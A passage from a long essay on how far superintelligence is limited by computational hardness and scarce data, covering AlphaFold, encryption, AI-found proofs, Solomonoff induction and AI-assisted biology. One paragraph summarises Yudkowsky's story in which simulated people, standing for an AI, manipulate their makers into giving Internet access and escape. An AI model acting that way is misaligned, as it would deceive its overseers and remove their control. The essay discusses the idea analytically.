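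I think Gwern is right about power. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin whom Gwern quotes, also argues that robots would only need better imperfect methods than ours to defeat humanity. Inference is a harder test because an answer can be close to the right one and still be wrong. A route that is 0.05% too long is nearly as good as the best one, but a detective who names someone very similar to the murderer has still named the wrong person.

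### AlphaFold and the protein-folding problem

Naam's example of protein folding has since become the best test of his argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. A computer checking a billion billion shapes per second would take about 10^22 years to try them all. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models where the chain lies on a grid.

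Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. In a 2020 contest to predict newly measured structures, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with nearly three for the next best entry. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold's success doesn't contradict the hardness proofs. Evolution tends to keep proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are probably nothing like the worst cases. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, rather than trying every shape or simulating the forces between atoms. The curators of that archive estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000, or around $17 billion for the whole collection. AlphaFold also compares each protein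 with its relatives in other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together are often touching in the folded shape.

Good data could mostly solve the problem of predicting protein structures, which people had thought needed an impossible amount of computation. This is encouraging for the claim about superintelligence, since other calculations that look hopeless may have similar shortcuts. But this shortcut came from measurements. A superintelligence in 1960, however clever, would have had to simulate the physics, because only a couple of protein structures and very few sequences were known.

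AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, not how the protein folds into it. Many proteins switch between several shapes, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. The program is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and often misses the effect of a single mutation.

Later programs have addressed some of these problems. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with drug molecules. In 2025 Microsoft's BioEmu generated the range of shapes a protein moves through, and Boltz-2, a program from MIT and the company Recursion, estimated how tightly a drug binds to its target. Its makers reported accuracy close to that of physical simulations at about a thousand times the speed. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, announced a system with more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of drug binding,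 but kept the system private.

Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found in 2025 that AlphaFold 3 and similar programs did much worse on drug–protein pairs unlike those in their training data. If the programs had learned the underlying physics, the gap should have been smaller.

### Ciphers and quantum computers

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) that AI and other advances were already giving us most of the benefits of P = NP while our codes remained unbroken, a situation he calls "Optiland." The difference arises because proteins and road networks have regularities that a program can learn, while cryptographers design ciphers to have none that an attacker can use.

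The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles a message using a secret key of 128 to 256 bits. A guess with 255 of 256 bits right produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong guess does, so an attacker can't work toward the answer by small improvements. The best published attack on the full cipher with 128-bit keys is only about four times faster than trying every key. Trying every 256-bit key would take about 500 million of Lloyd's one-kilogram computers the age of the universe.

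Nobody has proved that AES has no hidden weakness, and even a proof that P and NP are different wouldn't rule one out, because P versus NP is about worst cases, while a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. A superintelligence might find a flaw that cryptographers have missed. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos developed an attack on a simplified version of AES in July 2026.

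Even unlimited computing power could not break a cipher whose key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Every message of that length fits the scrambled text equally well, so an eavesdropper lacks the data needed to work out which one was sent.

Quantum computers would speed up some problems far more than others. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor big numbers in polynomial time, which would break much of the encryption that now protects websites. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm cuts an unstructured search of 2^n possibilities to about 2^(n/2) steps, and other researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. With it, Lloyd's computer could search 454 variables instead of 227. Finding a 256-bit AES key would still take about 2^128 steps, so the encryption would remain secure. Quantum computers would also help with Naam's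 chemistry, because they can simulate electrons directly, but few researchers expect them to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson considers it settled, barring a breakthrough in theory, that quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones on some tasks. He adds that large machines that correct their own errors are still in the future and their usefulness is an open question.

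Cryptographers have designed "post-quantum" codes to resist both classical and quantum computers, but AI has begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a method that quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that the company said its results had no practical consequences for today's systems.

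Two days later, US security agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but saw no immediate and widespread threat. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report that the National Security Agency nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

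AI labs may know more than they have published. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson, who relies on several sources he trusts, as "virtually certain" that the labs are holding back cryptographic "bombshells", but outsiders can't check this.

### Mathematics as a search for proofs

In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that searches for proofs. He argued that if it could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, retells the story because finding proofs is a standard example of an NP problem. A computer can quickly check a fully detailed proof, but there are about 10^22,000 ways to fill five pages with text, assuming about 15,000 characters and 30 symbols to choose from.

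No machine can search that space blindly, so any success depends on finding structure in it. One measure of progress is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The problem writers already knew the answers, so a high score doesn't show that a system can settle an open question.

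On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and it withdrew three the next day. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) counts 372 families of related results. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, and nobody appears to have reviewed the whole collection.

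People have examined another result from the same month much more closely. An OpenAI model wrote an eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which are troublesome exceptions in number theory, do not exist. According to 新智元, Bill Banks wrote a detailed 19-page explanation, Bryce Kerr cut the proof to six pages, and Ben Green of Oxford cut it to five. Mathematicians had missed a five-page argument for decades, so they had misjudged how hard the problem was. Other open problems may also have short solutions, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

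In October 2025, an OpenAI manager made the unchecked claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list hadn't known about.

The claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis has much stronger support. The conjecture, made in 1859, describes where a particular function equals zero, which controls how the primes are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he developed with Claude. He chose the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic had not expected Claude's methods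 to lead to a proof.

The Lean version is about 17 million lines long. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day after the proof's release, the organizations behind Lean and its main library certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the library's version of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had rerun the check himself and seen at least three others.

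This certification covers only the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge also claims a broader version. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

A proof can be correct even if no one understands it, and the computer check is strong evidence that this one is correct. AI therefore appears to have settled a question that people had failed to settle for more than 160 years. People may also have been getting closer to a proof. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof after nearly 12 years of work without AI, and his former adviser considered it credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic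 mathematician* (2026).

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. The axioms determine the answer to a provable question, so a machine needs no new data, and a proof checker can immediately verify whether its proof is correct. A historian who wants to know what two people said in a closed room in 1750 needs evidence and has no comparable way to check an answer.

### VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about limits

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern with many more terms. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13-by-13 grid has more than six billion terms.

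A computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 grid of numbers in a few hundred thousand operations by combining rows to eliminate entries. The best known exact method for the permanent of the same grid would take about 10^32 operations. Valiant conjectured that no efficient method for the permanent exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications required eventually exceeds every polynomial in the grid's size. In his notation, VP contains the families of formulas that these operations can compute efficiently, VNP is a class that includes all of VP as well as the permanent, and the conjecture is that VP ≠ VNP.

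People had proved very little of this hardness. According to 新智元, the best lower bound on the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an m-by-m matrix had stood at about m² log m for over forty years. For m = 100, that is around 66,000 operations, ignoring constant factors, which is some 27 orders of magnitude fewer than the best known method used.

Anthropic's 70-page paper names Claude as its only author. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that its proof has passed three independently written checking programs. But Anthropic states in its notes on the release, "No human mathematician has checked the proof." The remaining risk is that the theorem in the computer files differs from Valiant's conjecture. OpenAI reached the same conclusion by a different route and also supplied a Lean proof, which makes a mistake less likely.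 РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented but said researchers need time to study the proofs.

If the proofs are right, AI has shown that no superintelligence will ever find a polynomial-size sequence of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent, just as none will ever find a largest prime number. This limit applies only to exact computation. A randomized method that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published in 2001 can approximate the permanent in polynomial time when no number in the grid is negative. The limit also leaves P versus NP open, because a program that needs one acceptable route through Sweden doesn't have to compute a formula that describes every possible route.

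A day later OpenAI claimed in a paper to have a method that multiplies two n-by-n grids of numbers in roughly n^2.25 steps, and a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. This multiplication is most of the work in training a neural network, and the school method takes about n³ steps. For n = 10,000, the new method would take a billion steps instead of a trillion. But earlier methods had already cut the theoretical figure to about three billion, and programmers don't use them because their constant factors are enormous.

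These results have made Aaronson feel "for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far away. Such a proof would mean that no superintelligence could solve every NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Researchers would still have to find out, one problem at a time, whether the cases people care about are hard.

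## How much can be learned from little data without experiments

A superintelligence would still need observations to reason from, however fast it could compute. Yudkowsky thinks it could manage with very few, and he argues for this in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story that stops midway to explain its moral.

### A message from the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, people see stars across the galaxy begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. They read the sequence as a string of bits.

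The string is very repetitive. Each group of 32 bits differs from the next in only a few places, and the pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, as the rows of a picture would. The flickering stops after a month and a half. By then people have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, about as much as a small uncompressed photograph. The next picture arrives ten years later.

Scientists therefore have a decade to think about a single picture. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Two theories survive: one treats the picture as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, and the other treats it as a flat image of objects in five dimensions. The first 128 bits of the second picture rule out the automaton theory. The third picture requires a major revision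 of the remaining theory, because it is the first to show how the objects accelerate. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as predicted.

The senders are rather dim aliens, and the Earth is a simulation on their computer. People have half a billion years to think during three of the aliens' days, which is enough time to learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide Internet access, and escape. The people in the story stand for an AI and the aliens for us.

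Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends. Yudkowsky allowed that it might rank Newton's mechanics above relativity.

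The claim is less absurd than it sounds. The basic equations of physics are short, and mathematicians often develop the mathematics they require long before anyone needs it. Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, about sixty years before Einstein used it. A mind that already knew all that mathematics could try each piece of it on the apple.

One reader objected that the people in the story can also learn from their own world. They know about forces and moving objects before the first star flickers, whereas a mind that had only ever received the pictures would have nothing to compare them with. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in the text by arguing that mathematicians would invent projections and calculus even if they had never seen a solid object or a moving ball. That seems right for the mathematics, but knowing many possible geometries isn't enough to tell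 which one describes the world. The objection matters less for real AI systems, because they learn from a large part of what people have written, including centuries of physics.

### Solomonoff's ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, a theory that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff began to develop around 1960. It applies Bayes' rule with a particular prior. Every hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of observations, and a program L bits long gets the prior weight

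2^(−L)

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 110-bit program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a 100-bit one. The starting weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. The ideal reasoner runs every program and throws out those whose output disagrees with what it has seen. It then predicts the next bit by adding up the weights of the programs that remain.

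In principle, this method learns very efficiently. Suppose a 1,000-bit program describes the world correctly, and the reasoner always predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program is never eliminated, so the total never falls below that program's weight of 2^(−1000). The reasoner can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it goes on predicting.

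Three frames from a basic webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, hold about 22 million bits. Nobody knows exactly how long a program for the laws of physics must be, but a few thousand bits is a reasonable guess for the laws alone. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the quantity of data isn't the obstacle.

Thirty bits can single out one hypothesis in a billion, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion and each well-chosen bit rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. But this works only if the hypotheses predict different values for those bits. A standard DNA test supplies far more than the 33 bits needed to pick one person out of eight billion, yet it can't tell identical twins apart. Yudkowsky himself states that, on average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity reveals nothing about it.

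The guarantee about mistakes has the same limitation. It bounds how many wrong predictions the reasoner can make, but not how long the reasoner has to wait for an observation that exposes a wrong theory. If Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same value for every pixel in the video, the reasoner can use the wrong one forever without making a mistake.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A program that has printed nothing after a million steps might still print something on the next step. A computer can approximate Solomonoff induction by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to compute how close the approximation is.

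Trying the programs one by one is also infeasible in practice. Lloyd's ideal one-kilogram computer, running for the age of the universe, could not start every program of 228 bits, which is about 28 characters of text. A real superintelligence would have to find good hypotheses some other way, as physicists do. Yudkowsky accepts this, and said he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to making efficient use of its observations.

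Another difficulty, serious only when data are scarce, is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. A translator between the two languages has a fixed length, so enough relevant data will eventually outweigh the difference. With only three frames of an apple, the choice of language could determine which theory of gravity is preferred.

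### The apple in numbers

A webcam that takes 30 frames a second records a falling apple's position every 1/30 of a second. The apple falls about 1.1 centimeters further in the second interval than in the first, and its acceleration can be calculated from this difference. If each measured position is off by about a millimeter, the error in the difference is about 2.4 millimeters, so three frames give the acceleration to within about 22%. A fourth frame is needed to check that the acceleration is constant, because some parabola fits any three points exactly.

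Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly

GM/rc² ≈ 7 × 10^(−10)

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This is just under one part in a billion, or about a nanometer in a fall of one meter.

Averaging measurements reduces random error only by a factor of the square root of their number. Reducing the error from a millimeter to a nanometer, a factor of a million, therefore takes a million squared, or 10^12, frames. At 30 frames a second, that is more than a thousand years of video, and the remaining error would still be as large as the effect.

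Even this assumes that the errors are independent. If the lens makes every distance look 0.01% too long, a thousand years of video will contain the same error, which is about 100,000 times as large as the effect of relativity. Air causes a larger error, because buoyancy alone reduces an apple's downward acceleration by about 0.15%.

The nanometer is also a generous estimate of what the video could reveal. The observer has to work out the strength of gravity from the same fall, so a change of one part in a billion would just produce a slightly different figure for that strength. Relativity would show up only as a change in the shape of the fall, of roughly 10^(−16) meters over one meter, which is less than the width of a proton.

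Relativity can be tested over a short height with the right instrument. It predicts that time runs slightly faster higher up, and around 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the effect on gamma rays in a Harvard tower 22.5 meters tall. In 2022 physicists in Colorado detected it across a single millimeter, inside a cloud of extremely cold atoms. Gravity was no stronger in these experiments than in front of the webcam, but the experimenters built apparatus that responded to the difference between the theories, which the webcam doesn't detect.

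### Two apples and a hidden planet

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the apple claim in detail in 2023. He took it to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. The second part is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal admitted that other readings were possible. He wanted to know what an AI could deduce, and pointed out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations by chance.

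He grants that the AI would learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly, points near its center shift more than points near its edge, and the AI could infer from this that it is looking at a solid, three-dimensional object. Each later frame adds less, and once 20 frames have shown a steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing.

Next he imagined a video of two apples falling side by side. Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but the apples appear to fall straight down without moving closer together. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton's law.

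Some of titotal's figures need correcting. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a meter apart, the force is

F = Gm²/r² = 6.67 × 10^(−11) × 0.01/0.25 ≈ 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons

Dividing the force by an apple's mass of 0.1 kilograms gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^(−11) m/s². titotal gave 2 × 10^(−12) for both the force and the acceleration, so his figure for the acceleration is too small by a factor of more than ten. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days he calculated. But during a one-meter fall, which lasts less than half a second, each apple would move sideways by only about a fortieth of the width of a hydrogen atom. A gentle breeze pushes on the apple several billion times as hard as the other apple pulls on it, so his conclusion still holds.

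Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798. He used lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate twisting balance, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out even slight drafts. titotal points out that nobody does this kind of experiment by accident.

An AI that had only seen the video could explain the fall in several other ways. The ground might pull on everything equally, objects might naturally speed up unless something stops them, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation needs an object outside the picture that is some 10^25 times as massive as the apple. That object exists, but assuming it from the video alone would seem extravagant.

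titotal adds that the observations that favored Einstein over Newton came from telescopes. One was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. He puts it at 38 arcseconds per century, which was the first estimate, from 1859, and the accepted figure is about 43. That is roughly a hundredth of a degree in a hundred years.

He had also invited his readers to look for relativity in a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass. Both were computer animations, and the programs that made them included neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

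### What his readers answered

One reader questioned the assumption that Newton's theory is simpler than relativity. Relativity is much harder to compute with, but Solomonoff's prior counts the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run. Einstein's equation might look just as simple as Newton's to a mind that found curved geometry as natural as we find flat geometry. titotal replied that this argument was defensible for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electricity and magnetism, but not for someone with three frames. The reader declined to defend the three-frame claim.

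Others thought there was more to learn from the apple's surface, where shadows, reflections and perhaps drops of water show how light behaves, than from its fall. A theory of light leads naturally to relativity, and Einstein's first theory of relativity did grow out of the laws of electromagnetism. But a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, for broad bands of red, green and blue, and titotal pointed out that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from them.

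A more ambitious reply was that a purely Newtonian universe couldn't contain apples, because apples depend on chemistry and chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, and that a mind that simulated whole universes could work out which laws produce fruit. titotal answered that his animated apple had needed no chemistry. The reply still has some force for the ideal reasoner, which can run every possible universe and could find that a short set of laws explains apples better than a long description of one apple. It is much less use to a physical superintelligence, which would first need to obtain the computing power.

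Another reader noted that a complete hypothesis has to explain the picture as well as state the laws of physics. It must specify that there is a camera, where it is pointing and how it turns light into numbers, which might take many more bits than describing gravity. An ideal reasoner could then prefer strange laws that happen to make the camera easier to describe.

titotal's spaceship, oddly enough, may be the best route from an apple to relativity. Einstein began from the observation that a person in a closed, accelerating box would see objects fall just as they do on Earth. An AI that noticed this might well go on to think of curved space and time. But the observation helps precisely because the two situations look the same, so the video contains no evidence about which is real. A superintelligence could easily have general relativity on its list after three frames, or even before the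 first. Nothing in the frames would give it a reason to move the theory up the list.

A reader of Yudkowsky's story asked for a proof of concept in which a limited version of the ideal reasoner would be given three pictures of a falling ball. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to pass the test would be too dangerous to test. Researchers have since tried easier versions with much more data. In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on about thirty years of data on the movements of planets and moons, and recovered Newton's law of gravity. They had built two of Newton's laws of motion into the program. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) built in no such laws when they trained a language-model-style network on simulated orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its predictions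 did not follow Newton's law of gravity. A better system might do better, but good predictions evidently don't guarantee that a program has found the law behind them.

### From Vulcan to "thinkism"

Two 19th-century predictions in astronomy come close to a fair test of how far reasoning can go on little data. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier concluded from small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. In 1859 Le Verrier likewise proposed that unseen matter close to the Sun caused an anomaly he had discovered in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. General relativity eventually explained the anomaly.

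Le Verrier's reasoning was about equally good when he predicted Neptune and when he predicted Vulcan, and his success with Neptune made a hidden planet the sensible guess in 1859. A superintelligence might also have considered curved space and time as an explanation, but it would still have needed observations to find out whether Vulcan existed.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He was replying to people who expected a superintelligence to cure aging soon after it arrived. He argued that no amount of thinking will reveal how cells age, because somebody has to watch them age. Computers can speed up the analysis and some of the simulations, but not the cell's metabolism.

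Kelly is right about problems where nobody has made the relevant measurements. When those measurements exist, thought can replace many new experiments, as AlphaFold did after learning from half a century of measured protein structures. Researchers can also look for quicker tests, such as measuring a chemical in the blood that reliably predicts lifespan. That would let them judge an anti-aging drug in months, but only after long studies of people had shown that the chemical does predict lifespan.

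In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (which shares its title with the critical account of Kurzweil), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to estimate how much additional intelligence would help, much as economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker. He listed other factors that could limit progress: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos and other complexity, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physics, for example, already has many clever people but too little data, and a superintelligence might do little for the field beyond speeding up the design of a bigger accelerator.

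He still expected AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that people could have made many of them much earlier. In 1987, for example, scientists first reported the DNA repeats now called CRISPR, but nobody turned the system into a gene-editing tool until 2012. He also expected AI to get around the obstacles over time, for instance by designing faster experiments.

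Tenfold is an enormous claim by ordinary standards, but it is far less than the advantage of thousands of times that Vinge gave human imagination over natural selection. Amodei and Kelly agree that the world limits how fast progress can go, but disagree about how much of the present delay comes from that limit and how much from people being slow to have ideas.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect more of the delay to come from the outside world. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because developers have to learn much of what they need by using a technology in practice. Their examples include self-driving cars, which companies had to introduce slowly because mistakes on the road can kill people.

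In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. They would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. Driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, a fleet of 100 cars would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and 10,000 cars would take about six and a half weeks. A more intelligent engineer might design a safer car, but the time needed to prove that it is safe depends mostly on how many cars are on the road.

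### An enzyme in the archives

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence about how much AI can find in existing data. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the model made its discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists, who had asked it to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

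*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours on more than 200,000 known enzymes of this kind and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One copy found a long series of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic claimed the repeats and a neighboring protein as new. Its laboratory then showed that the repeats produce distinct short pieces of RNA. Such a search can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, according to a company statement in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

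Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that he had found the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", but had not yet published his results. He had also shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. Claude's analysis used the same 2022 experiment that his team had analyzed a year earlier. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew of the work.

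Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre acknowledged that he couldn't be sure his work had influenced the result and that it could be a coincidence. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concludes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. Mestre also told Sabah, in *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), that the task was narrow and that experts had already prepared the data, so the model was searching where specialists had directed it.

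Whoever deserves the credit, the repeats were in public databases and nobody had published a description of them. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people leave a great deal of evidence unused. If Claude worked from the sequences alone, it did in a day what had taken specialists much longer. But that is disputed, and the search is much weaker evidence about AI if Mestre's drafts somehow guided Claude. An outside group could get better evidence by repeating the search on enzymes that no one has studied.

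Researchers haven't yet determined from the sequences what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News that the results were interesting but showed neither gene editing nor a mechanism. The history of CRISPR suggests how the work might continue. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others compared CRISPR sequences with databases and noticed that some matched the DNA of viruses. From this existing data, they proposed that bacteria use the sequences as a defense. Two years later, experimenters at the food company Danisco confirmed the proposal by exposing bacteria to viruses and showing that the survivors had added matching pieces of viral DNA.

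### Proteins that someone had to make

Vaults are hollow protein shells that animal cells contain by the thousand. Biologists discovered them in 1986 and still don't know what they are for. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found possible vault proteins in 29 major groups of bacteria and in several other kinds of organism. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Claude then helped to choose 44 genes, which researchers put into bacteria. Fifteen of the genes produced protein that the team could purify, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like shells. Some of Claude's other suggestions led to useless experiments.

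Outside scientists valued the laboratory work more than the search. In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas says that earlier research had already hinted at such proteins in bacteria, and that the real advance was showing they form shells. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, finds it hard to separate what Claude contributed from what the company's money did. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

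Protein design gives a cleaner measure because a laboratory can count how many designs work. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, more than 20% of Claude's designs bound to their targets, though the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10 to 15%.

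If each design has a 12% chance of working, independently of the others, a researcher has to test 24 designs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Better design that raises the success rate to 20% reduces this to 14, but the researcher still has to do those tests, and The Next Web notes that this physical checking takes weeks.

The rate was lower for a harder problem. The investment research firm Citrini, which has no scientists on its staff, used an unreleased version of Claude to design proteins against scorpion venom and presented the result as an antidote. Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó un* (2026) reports that the model produced 318,484 designs in 64 hours of autonomous work. Two outside laboratories tested 211 of them, and 17, or 8%, bound to a toxin. Nobody had tested whether any of the 17 stops the venom from working, even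 in cells. Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel, who works on antivenoms in Denmark, said that finding something that binds a toxin is relatively easy and turning it into a medicine is the hard part.

Automated laboratories speed up the tests themselves. BigHat Biosciences connected Claude to its laboratory data system, and Claude proposed changes to two antibody fragments that might become medicines. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* reports that the company made and tested about 1,010 versions in ten weeks. The best version of one fragment bound its cancer target more than ten times as tightly as the original and stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher. The best version of the other clumped together more than 100 times more slowly.

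A fragment of 120 amino acids, a typical length, has 2,280 versions with one change and about 2.6 million with two. A thousand tests covered a tiny part of these possibilities, so good guesses must have mattered a lot. But the program could improve its guesses because the laboratory kept sending back results, at a rate of about 14 a day. This fits Amodei's picture better than Kelly's, since intelligence and faster experiments each made the other more useful. The evidence is not conclusive for either, however, because the report includes no comparison with the same laboratory working without Claude.

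Tests on people remain slow. Inc. Russia reports that most of this drug work has not reached human trials. The founder of Mithril Medicine, who was its only employee, coordinated 11 outside laboratories with Claude's help. He went from an idea for treating two rare muscle diseases to encouraging results in mice in less than 18 months. If the treatments hold up, the first human trials cannot start before the end of 2028.

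## Reconstructing people and past events from surviving records

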